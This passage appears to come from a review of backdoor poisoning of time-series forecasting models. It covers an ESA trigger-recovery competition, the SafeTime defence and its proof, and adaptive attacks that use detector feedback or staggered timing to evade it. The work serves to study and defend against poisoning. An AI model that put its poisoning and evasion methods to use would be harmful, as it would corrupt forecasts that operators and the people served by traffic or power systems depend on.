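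The victim can't tell how much of the backdoor remains. After every repair, the model's error on clean data stayed close to a clean model's, and the victim would need the trigger, the target pattern and a clean model to calculate the removal rate. Repairing the model with half the data is safer, but it repeats much of the training that the platform was supposed to save the victim.

Unlike FDER, the removal rate uses a clean model as its reference, but it doesn't penalise a defence that ruins the forecaster, and such a defence could score above 100%. A perfect repair could score below 100%, because the clean model's target error is measured on inputs without a trigger.

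### Reconstructing hidden triggers

A defender can also try to work out the trigger from the model. Specialists can then judge whether any pattern recovered looks like an attack or a harmless event that the model learned to expect, such as a spacecraft manoeuvre. The European Space Agency's competition on spacecraft telemetry tested this kind of trigger recovery from May to August 2025. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 217 teams.

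The organisers trained one clean model on three telemetry channels, then fine-tuned it 45 times to produce the models under test. Forty-four of these each had a different hidden trigger, and one had none. Each model took 400 time steps as input and forecast the next 400. A trigger lasted 75 steps, or 12.5 hours, and made the model repeat the trigger's pattern in its forecast.

Teams received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 models under test, but not the poisoned data. They also knew how long the triggers were and that the models copied them, which a real defender might not know.

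For each trigger, a team submitted 225 values, 75 for each of three channels. The score for each value was its error divided by the trigger's range, capped at 1. The range always included zero, so a constant trigger of −0.05 had a range of 0.05. If a team submitted −0.04 for one value of that trigger, the error was 0.01 and the score was 0.2. The competition averaged the scores over all values and triggers, and a lower average was better.

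| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' baseline method | 0.150 |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

An empty answer scores fairly well because most of the triggers affected only one channel. For those triggers, at least 150 of the 225 values are zero, so an empty answer can score no worse than 0.333 on them. The winning score of 0.044 is 74% lower than an empty answer's, while the organisers' method scored only 13% lower. If all the winner's error were on the one attacked channel, the error there would average about 13% of the trigger's range.

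Only half the teams scored better than an empty answer, and 34% scored better than the organisers' method, many of them by reusing the public notebook. Kotowski and colleagues based the final ranking on 30 of the models and used the other 15 for the public scores during the competition. This split reduced the advantage of tuning a method to the public scores.

The winning method tried 35 simple shapes, adjusted the most promising one and refined it by gradient descent. It then added this candidate trigger to an input, measured how the forecast changed, and used that change as the next candidate. Repeating this step can lead to the true trigger, because that trigger reproduces itself in the forecast. The step would not work the same way for BackTime, whose target pattern differs from its trigger.

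The score measures how closely a reconstructed trigger matches the planted values, not whether it activates the backdoor. Some models reacted almost as strongly when the trigger moved by a few time steps, so a team could find a working trigger and still lose points for its position.

The model without a trigger was a test for false alarms, and 170 teams correctly submitted zeros for it. One such model is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. The second-placed team also entered its zeros by hand, after its method failed to converge on an answer.

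The winning program took over 13 hours for the 45 models, about 17 minutes each, while the second-placed program took about an hour for all 45. Both would need a much larger search if the trigger's length and the delay before its effect were unknown. For future competitions, Kotowski and colleagues propose triggers from BackTime or BadTime, several triggers in one model, and a limit on computing time.

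## Searching for the repeated target that a backdoor must leave

An attacker can choose from countless triggers, so a defence that searches for one has little information about what to look for. The attacker has less freedom in choosing the target pattern, because a forecaster learns the false forecast only from the false values that follow triggers in its training data. Obioma and colleagues built a defence, SafeTime, on this idea. It searches a series for planted targets before anyone trains a model on it. SafeTime uses only the suspect series, the lengths of the history and forecast, and the number of time steps in a day, so it needs no clean data or information about the attack.

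### Why false targets cannot average out

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the futures that followed similar histories. Suppose the same trigger comes before four traffic counts in the training data, each originally 200 vehicles, and the attacker changes them to 240, 230, 250 and 240. A forecast of 240, their average, has a total squared error of 200, while a forecast of 200 has one of 6,600, so the model learns to forecast 240. The attacker can vary the individual values, but their average has to differ from 200 to change the forecast. If the attacker wrote 240, 160, 240 and 160, the model would still forecast 200.

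Obioma and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let X be a history and Y₀ the future that would naturally have followed it. T is 1 if the history contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and Δ is the attacker's change to the future. The future in the training series is then

Y = Y₀ + T·Δ

For the forecaster f* with the lowest possible expected squared error, every triggered history satisfies

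f*(X) − E[Y₀ | X, T = 1] = E[Δ | X, T = 1]

Here E[… | X, T = 1] is the average over the futures that can follow that history. The left side is the distance between the model's forecast and the natural continuation. The right side is the average change the attacker made after such histories. For a backdoor to work, the left side must be nonzero, so the right side must be nonzero too.

The proof has four steps:

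1. The trigger is part of the history, so X already determines T. The model needs no separate signal to tell it that a trigger is there.
2. For a given history, the expected squared error of a forecast f is Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X] − f)². The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when f equals E[Y | X]. The best forecast is therefore the average future.
3. After a trigger, Y = Y₀ + Δ, so the average future is E[Y₀ | X, T = 1] + E[Δ | X, T = 1].
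4. Subtracting the natural average from both sides gives the proposition. If the attacker's average change is zero, the forecast equals the natural continuation and there is no backdoor.

The proof also assumes that triggers occur with probability above zero and that Y₀ and Δ have finite mean squares. Its result applies to the best possible forecaster with unlimited data, and a real network trained on a few hundred poisoning events only approximates that forecaster.

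The proposition limits stealth because an attacker who wants to move the forecast by 40 vehicles has to move the training targets by 40 vehicles on average. Adding random variation to each target hides the change in any single event but not in the average. With 470 independent events, a random variation of 20 vehicles per event shrinks to 20/√470, or about 0.9 vehicles, in the average. The average change of 40 vehicles would then be obvious to anyone who knew where the events were. A defender doesn't know where they are, so SafeTime has to search for them.

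### What the proposition leaves open

The proposition covers squared error, but most of the models in the study minimised Smooth L1, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. A model trained on absolute error learns the median future instead of the mean. Suppose five futures are all 200 vehicles, and the attacker changes them to 240, 240, 240, 140 and 140. The changes average zero, but the median rises to 240, so the model learns a backdoor.

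Obioma and colleagues therefore retrained one forecaster, FEDformer, with squared error and with absolute error, and tested SafeTime on BackTime and on TDBA, the delayed-target attack by Liu and colleagues. After SafeTime, the implanted effect (the attack success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it) was at most 0.044 in every case but one. The exception was TDBA on weather data with squared error, where the effect was 0.230 and varied widely between training runs. TDBA's trigger had an even larger effect, 0.648, on a model trained on clean weather data with the same loss, so the remaining effect need not come from the poison.

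The attacker can also raise the targets after some histories and lower them after others, so that the average change across the whole series is zero. The model can still learn both responses because it can tell the histories apart. The proposition allows this kind of backdoor, and a defender who only averaged all the events would miss it.

The proposition also doesn't set a minimum size for the attacker's change. A small change moves the forecast only slightly, but in a noisy series even a change large enough to be useful to the attacker may be hard to tell from natural variation.

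Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every detector must assume something about how poison differs from natural data. In one of their examples, adding hats to some photographs of cats made an image classifier treat hats as a sign of a cat. The altered photographs were plausible and correctly labelled, so nothing marked the hat as a trigger rather than an ordinary feature. SafeTime assumes that planted targets recur more than ordinary behaviour at the same time of day. A machine that starts at irregular hours and always draws the same surge of power could break this assumption without any attacker.

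### How closely planted targets repeat

To test the assumption, Obioma and colleagues compared poisoned stretches with ordinary ones using correlation, which is 1 when two stretches have the same shape, even at different levels. The table shows median correlations within a channel for BackTime.

| Dataset | Triggers at different events | Target patterns at different events | Clean data at the same time on the next day |
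|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.225 |
| PEMS04 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.199 |
| Weather | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.345 |
| Electricity | 0.780 | 1.000 | 0.908 |

Target patterns also had a correlation of 1.000 between channels that the attacker poisoned at the same moment. The scores are perfect because BackTime and TDBA both copy one fixed shape and change only its starting level, so they are not evidence that every backdoor must repeat its target.

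The last column shows why repetition alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. Electricity use follows almost the same curve each day, so a detector that flagged every repeated shape would also flag ordinary evening use. For repetition to reveal a planted target, the target has to repeat more than the daily cycle does.

### How SafeTime finds and replaces the targets

SafeTime works in six stages:

1. It looks for moments when a channel, or a group of channels, moves unusually for the time of day. Some groups contain channels that normally move together. Others contain channels that have extreme values at the same moments for no ordinary reason.
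2. It takes the shape of the data around these moments, averages the shapes into a template, and measures how well each channel matches it. It then moves each moment by a random number of whole days and measures the match again, 200 times.
3. It flags channels that match the template far better at the original moments than at the shifted ones. The template leaves out the channel under test, so a channel cannot incriminate itself. SafeTime also tests channels alone, by comparing each one's unusual moments with one another.
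4. It predicts each flagged channel from channels that are not under suspicion, and checks whether the repeated shape remains in the prediction errors. If it doesn't, the shape was probably ordinary behaviour that the channels share. This stage can also add channels that the earlier ones missed.
5. It replaces every training target on the flagged channels with an estimate from the unflagged channels at the same moment.
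6. The operator trains any forecaster on the result in the usual way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planted shape matches the template with an average score of 0.90, while the shifted moments average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The planted shape then scores 14 standard deviations above its reference. The morning rise in traffic might also score 0.90, but it would score about 0.88 on other mornings, so it would be only 0.4 standard deviations above its reference.

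SafeTime then compares each channel's result with those of other channels and raises the threshold according to the number of tests. For a PEMS03 channel tested alone, the threshold is about 4.7 standard deviations. The threshold does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, because its calculation assumes a normal distribution and SafeTime has already selected the most unusual moments.

Stage 5 leaves the histories unchanged. If a trigger comes before a false rise to 240 vehicles, the model now trains on the same trigger followed by the estimate from other sensors, say 201 vehicles. The model learns that nothing special follows the trigger, although SafeTime never located the trigger. Replacing all the targets on a flagged channel also removes false values whose position SafeTime missed. However, the model then learns even that channel's ordinary behaviour from estimates.

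Obioma and colleagues removed parts of the detector to see which ones mattered. The complete version found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels, or 99.8%, and wrongly flagged 124 others. Without the tests on groups of channels, it found only 915. Without the comparison with other channels' results, it found all 2,765 but wrongly flagged 965. Removing stage 4 raised the number of wrong flags to 173.

### Effect on the backdoors

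The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the implanted effect, averaged over five datasets and six forecasting models. The last row shows the results for models trained on clean data and given the same triggers.

| Training | BackTime, ASR | BackTime, implanted effect | TDBA, ASR | TDBA, implanted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defence | 0.795 | 0.644 | 0.540 | 0.185 |
| Poisoned, SafeTime | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.320 | 0.030 |
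| Poisoned, TimeGuard | 0.311 | 0.181 | 0.551 | 0.211 |
| Clean data | 0.230 | 0.115 | 0.489 | 0.207 |

SafeTime removed 98% of BackTime's implanted effect. The remaining effect was smaller than in models trained without any poison, probably because SafeTime trains the model on hundreds of triggers followed by ordinary future values, while the clean models' training data contains no triggers.

Better detection would hardly have improved these results. When Obioma and colleagues gave the method the true list of attacked channels and altered steps, the remaining effects were 0.011 for BackTime and 0.022 for TDBA.

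SafeTime was also tested against two newer attacks, DEBA-MTS and IFBA, which choose the channels and times to poison differently from BackTime. IFBA also adapts its trigger to the surrounding data. On FEDformer, the implanted effect of the two attacks ranged from 0.577 to 0.998 without a defence and was at most 0.051 with SafeTime.

The paper's abstract gives 0.096 as the largest effect that remained after SafeTime, but the detailed results include higher values. With a model called iTransformer, IFBA's remaining effect was 0.124 on PEMS04 and 0.122 on PEMS08, although SafeTime had flagged 92 of the 93 attacked channels on PEMS04 and all 51 on PEMS08. Flagging the attacked channels therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. iTransformer also reacts to BackTime's triggers after clean training, so part of the remaining effect may come from the model's own sensitivity.

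SafeTime usually improved forecasts on clean inputs, because the poison had made those forecasts worse. Clean error fell by an average of 8.0% under BackTime and 3.9% under TDBA. On weather data poisoned by DEBA-MTS, however, SafeTime wrongly flagged 9 channels and FEDformer's clean error tripled, from 10.12 to 30.34. Under IFBA, FEDformer's clean error rose by between 5% and 32% on four of the five datasets.

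### False flags on clean data

A defender doesn't know whether a series contains poison, so an evaluator also has to run the defence on clean data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most did not discuss what happens when the data is clean. Obioma and colleagues did test this case.

| Dataset | Channels | Wrongly flagged | Average change in clean error |
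|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 2 | +0.19% |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 0 | +0.22% |
| PEMS08 | 170 | 3 | −0.54% |
| Weather | 21 | 8 | +4.40% |
| Electricity | 321 | 3 | −0.13% |

SafeTime flagged nothing on PEMS04, so the training data stayed the same and the 0.22% change must come from differences between training runs. Changes of this size on the other datasets therefore mean little. The weather result is a concern because SafeTime flagged 8 of 21 clean channels. The average change on the weather dataset also combines very different results across models, from a 13% fall in error for TimesNet to a 37% rise for Informer.

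SafeTime produced at least one false flag on four of the five clean series, so a single flag isn't enough reason to reject a series or accuse a supplier. The false flags are tolerable mainly because SafeTime responds to them by replacing a few targets, which does much less harm than rejecting good data.

The number of false flags also depends on the settings, much more than the detection rate does. The default settings gave 16 false flags across the five clean series. Increasing the number of random shifts from 200 to 400 raised this to 54, and using a stricter threshold instead raised it to 38, although both changes might seem likely to reduce false alarms. SafeTime found between 99.6% and 99.9% of the attacked channels whichever setting the researchers changed.

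The extra computing time is modest. Detection and replacement took about 13 minutes on PEMS03 with one processor core, and they need to run only once, however many models an operator trains on the resulting data. TimeGuard added about 14 minutes on a graphics processor for each model.

### Testing TimeGuard again

TimeGuard also needs no clean data. During training, it selects which windows of each channel to learn from. Obioma and colleagues ran the official program with its published settings on the same poisoned series. TimeGuard left an ASR of 0.311 under BackTime and 0.551 under TDBA, compared with 0.138 and 0.320 for SafeTime. It also raised the average clean error by 3.9% and 6.2%.

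On TDBA, the implanted effect that TimeGuard left, 0.211, is almost the same as a clean model's 0.207, so little of it need come from the poison. The result still looks like a complete failure, because the ASR without any defence was 0.540. SafeTime's much lower result shows that it also reduces the model's natural reaction to the trigger, which is useful but different from removing poison.

Against the BackTime attack, TimeGuard removed 72% of the implanted effect. It did worse than SafeTime mostly because of the weather data, where it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.692. On the other four datasets it left an ASR between 0.178 and 0.244, much closer to SafeTime's 0.023 to 0.198.

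Nguyen and colleagues had reported one of TimeGuard's best results on weather data, where it raised BackTime's average target error from 15.9 to 66.5. The two studies used different sets of models, and TimeGuard's benefit varies so much from model to model that an average over three can hide a failure on one. In the new test on weather data, TimeGuard more than tripled FEDformer's target error but raised TimesNet's by only 11%.

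SafeTime's developers, who were testing a competing defence, did not adjust TimeGuard to the new models. TimeGuard still did better in some cases. When an attacker poisoned a single electricity channel, for example, the average ASR was 0.001 with TimeGuard and 0.134 with SafeTime.

### Removing the trigger, the target or the timing

SafeTime might detect the attacks for a reason other than their targets. To test this, Obioma and colleagues removed parts of the poison one at a time. They did this with BackTime and with a second poison on PEMS03, whose targets all had the same average rise but a different shape at each event. The table shows the results for the second poison, which attacked 107 channels.

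| Triggers present | Change to the targets | Same moments on all channels | Attacked channels flagged | Implanted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Shared rise, varied shapes | Yes | 107 | 0.748 |
| No | Shared rise, varied shapes | Yes | 107 | 0.652 |
| Yes | None | Yes | 107 | 0.019 |
| Yes | Varied shapes only | Yes | 107 | 0.025 |
| No | Varied shapes only | Yes | 0 | 0.085 |
| Yes | Shared rise, varied shapes | No | 88 | 0.048 |
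| No | Shared rise, varied shapes | No | 68 | 0.057 |

The second row supports the main argument. The shared rise was enough to implant a strong effect and expose all 107 channels, even with no triggers in the training data. The effect almost disappeared when the shared rise was absent, as the proposition predicts for changes that average out.

SafeTime also responds to repeated triggers. In the third row, they caused it to flag every attacked channel, even though the targets were natural and the model learned almost no backdoor. A flag therefore shows that a pattern recurs unusually often, whether or not there is a working backdoor.

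The timing of the poisoning mattered more than the trigger. When the researchers poisoned different channels at different moments, SafeTime missed some channels, but the implanted effect fell to about 0.05. BackTime's effect also fell, from 0.806 to 0.083, although SafeTime still flagged all 107 channels. In these tests, staggering the timing to avoid detection removed most of the attack's effect.

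### Attacking the defence as part of the evaluation

The four published attacks were not designed to evade SafeTime, so testing against them cannot show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to design new attacks specifically against it. Their advice concerns inputs altered while a model is in use, but the same reasoning applies to training data. According to Abad and colleagues, only about 58% of the papers on backdoor defences considered an attacker who knows the defence.

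An evaluator must first state what the attacker knows. In the SafeTime study, the attacker had the algorithm, its settings and the exact series the defender would receive, so the attacker could run SafeTime privately and see which channels it flagged before delivering the poison. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as a random number that is easy to replace and impossible to extract, but they reject a test that relies on the attacker not knowing the method.

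The evaluator should also report how hard the attacker searched. Obioma and colleagues tried 70 candidate poisons over five datasets, changing the planted targets on flagged channels for up to six rounds. If each dataset had 14 candidates, running SafeTime on all 70 would take less than nine hours on one processor core. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, reports that its own search took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark. The tasks differ, but a determined attacker could clearly run a longer search than the one used to test SafeTime.

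Lastly, the evaluator has to train models on the final poison without the defence to check whether the poison still works, since an attacker can always escape detection by making the poison harmless. The evaluator also has to train models with the defence to check whether the effect survives. The table gives FEDformer's results for one version of the adaptive attack, which kept a shared rise in the targets and used SafeTime's flags to guide the search.

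| Dataset | Attacked channels flagged | Implanted effect, no defence | Implanted effect, SafeTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 107 of 107 | 0.725 | 0.003 |
| PEMS04 | 92 of 92 | 0.606 | 0.004 |
| PEMS08 | 51 of 51 | 0.699 | −0.008 |
| Weather | 6 of 6 | 0.929 | 0.003 |
| Electricity | 95 of 96 | 0.938 | 0.009 |

Two harder tests gave similar results. In one, the planted targets shared a direction but had no average rise. In the other, the changes had opposite signs after different histories and averaged about zero, a case the averaging argument does not cover. SafeTime still flagged all 107 attacked channels on PEMS03 and 95 of 96 on electricity data. Where these attacks worked, their remaining effect was at most 0.049.

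SafeTime missed one electricity channel, so the attacker restored the other 95 to their original values and kept a backdoor that SafeTime never flagged. In two versions of this attack, the effect on the remaining channel was 0.542 and 0.565 without a defence, and 0.495 and 0.559 with SafeTime. Whether the attack is still worthwhile depends on which channel remains, since a false forecast for a large customer could matter more than many for small ones. However, the attacker couldn't choose which channel would survive, and none survived on the other four datasets.

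This result shows why a detection rate of 99% can mislead. The rate is an average across channels, but an attacker with access to the detector needs only the channels it misses.

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an adaptive attack does better than an ordinary one and that a larger search would not improve it. Here, feedback from SafeTime gave no advantage: poisons that used it kept an effect of at most 0.009, compared with 0.015 for those that did not. This could mean that SafeTime is robust, or that the search was poor at finding weaknesses. One way to tell is to run the same search against a deliberately weakened version of SafeTime. If the search can't defeat that version either, its failure against the real one is only weak evidence that SafeTime is robust.

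The search also screened candidates only by the number of channels that SafeTime flagged, so it could have missed a poison that SafeTime detects but fails to neutralise. Training a model for every candidate would avoid this problem but take much more computation.

Obioma and colleagues attacked the replacement stage separately, by altering the channels that SafeTime uses for its estimates. This raised the average ASR after SafeTime from 0.069 to at most 0.128. They also planted decoys on clean channels to trigger false flags. SafeTime flagged all 216 decoys but still found 626 of the 627 attacked channels, and the median clean error rose by 1.6%.

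### Fainter and smaller attacks

A repeated target is harder to find when it occurs on fewer channels or at fewer moments. Obioma and colleagues tested 15 weaker settings of BackTime on three datasets, changing one property at a time. Without a defence, all 15 still had an implanted effect of at least 0.318. SafeTime reduced the ASR to at most 0.172, while TimeGuard left it above 0.4 in four cases.

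The 0.172 came from weather data with poisoning events at 1% of the time steps. SafeTime found all six attacked channels there, but its replacements raised the clean error by 83%. A reader who saw only the ASR would count this as a success.

Combining several of these changes sometimes defeated the detector. With one combination on PEMS04, SafeTime found only 11 of the 31 attacked channels and reduced the ASR only from 0.297 to 0.253. The attack was already weak, since the rate without a trigger was 0.172. On PEMS03, SafeTime missed a faint attack on a single channel, and the ASR was 0.232 without the defence and 0.228 with it. A clean model had an ASR of 0.191 with the same trigger, so little of this success came from the poison.

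Other attacks on single channels were stronger, and SafeTime usually found them. In another set of 15 tests, which used three different poisons on each of five datasets, it flagged the attacked channel every time. This result depends heavily on the test that examines each channel alone. Without that test, SafeTime found only 1 of the 14 attacks that the researchers retested.

### When half the channels contain poison

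SafeTime uses the clean channels to estimate what the attacked ones should have recorded, so it assumes that the attacker has altered only a minority of channels. This is true at the standard 30% rate but not for every possible attack.

At 50%, SafeTime still worked in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset and model, finding at least 98.8% of the attacked channels and leaving an implanted effect of at most 0.093. In the other case, a poison designed against the PatchTST model on electricity data, it found 1 of 160 attacked channels and left an effect of 0.949. TimeGuard reduced the effect to 0.007 in the same test. Averaging over all 30 combinations would understate this failure, which would have left an operator with that model and that series almost unprotected.

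Obioma and colleagues did not design SafeTime for an attack on every channel, which would leave no clean channels to estimate from. Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard against such an attack and obtained an FDER of 0.748, well above the 0.5 that a defence scores by doing nothing.

SafeTime also relies on a daily cycle to define what is ordinary. Traffic and electricity use suit this approach well. Weather data has a much weaker cycle and produced the most false flags, but it also has only 21 channels, so SafeTime had fewer to compare. The study did not test exchange rates, spacecraft telemetry or other series without a clear daily cycle. Adapting SafeTime to such data would require choosing another reference, such as a machine's operating cycle, and measuring the false flags again.

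The evidence so far comes from one paper, in which the developers tested their own defence. All the main experiments used forecasts of 12 steps, and the four published attacks plant targets in similar ways. Obioma and colleagues had to write their own version of IFBA from its published description. The proposition holds for squared error under any attack, but the detection rates depend on these choices. An independent test should include longer forecasts and attackers who search for longer.
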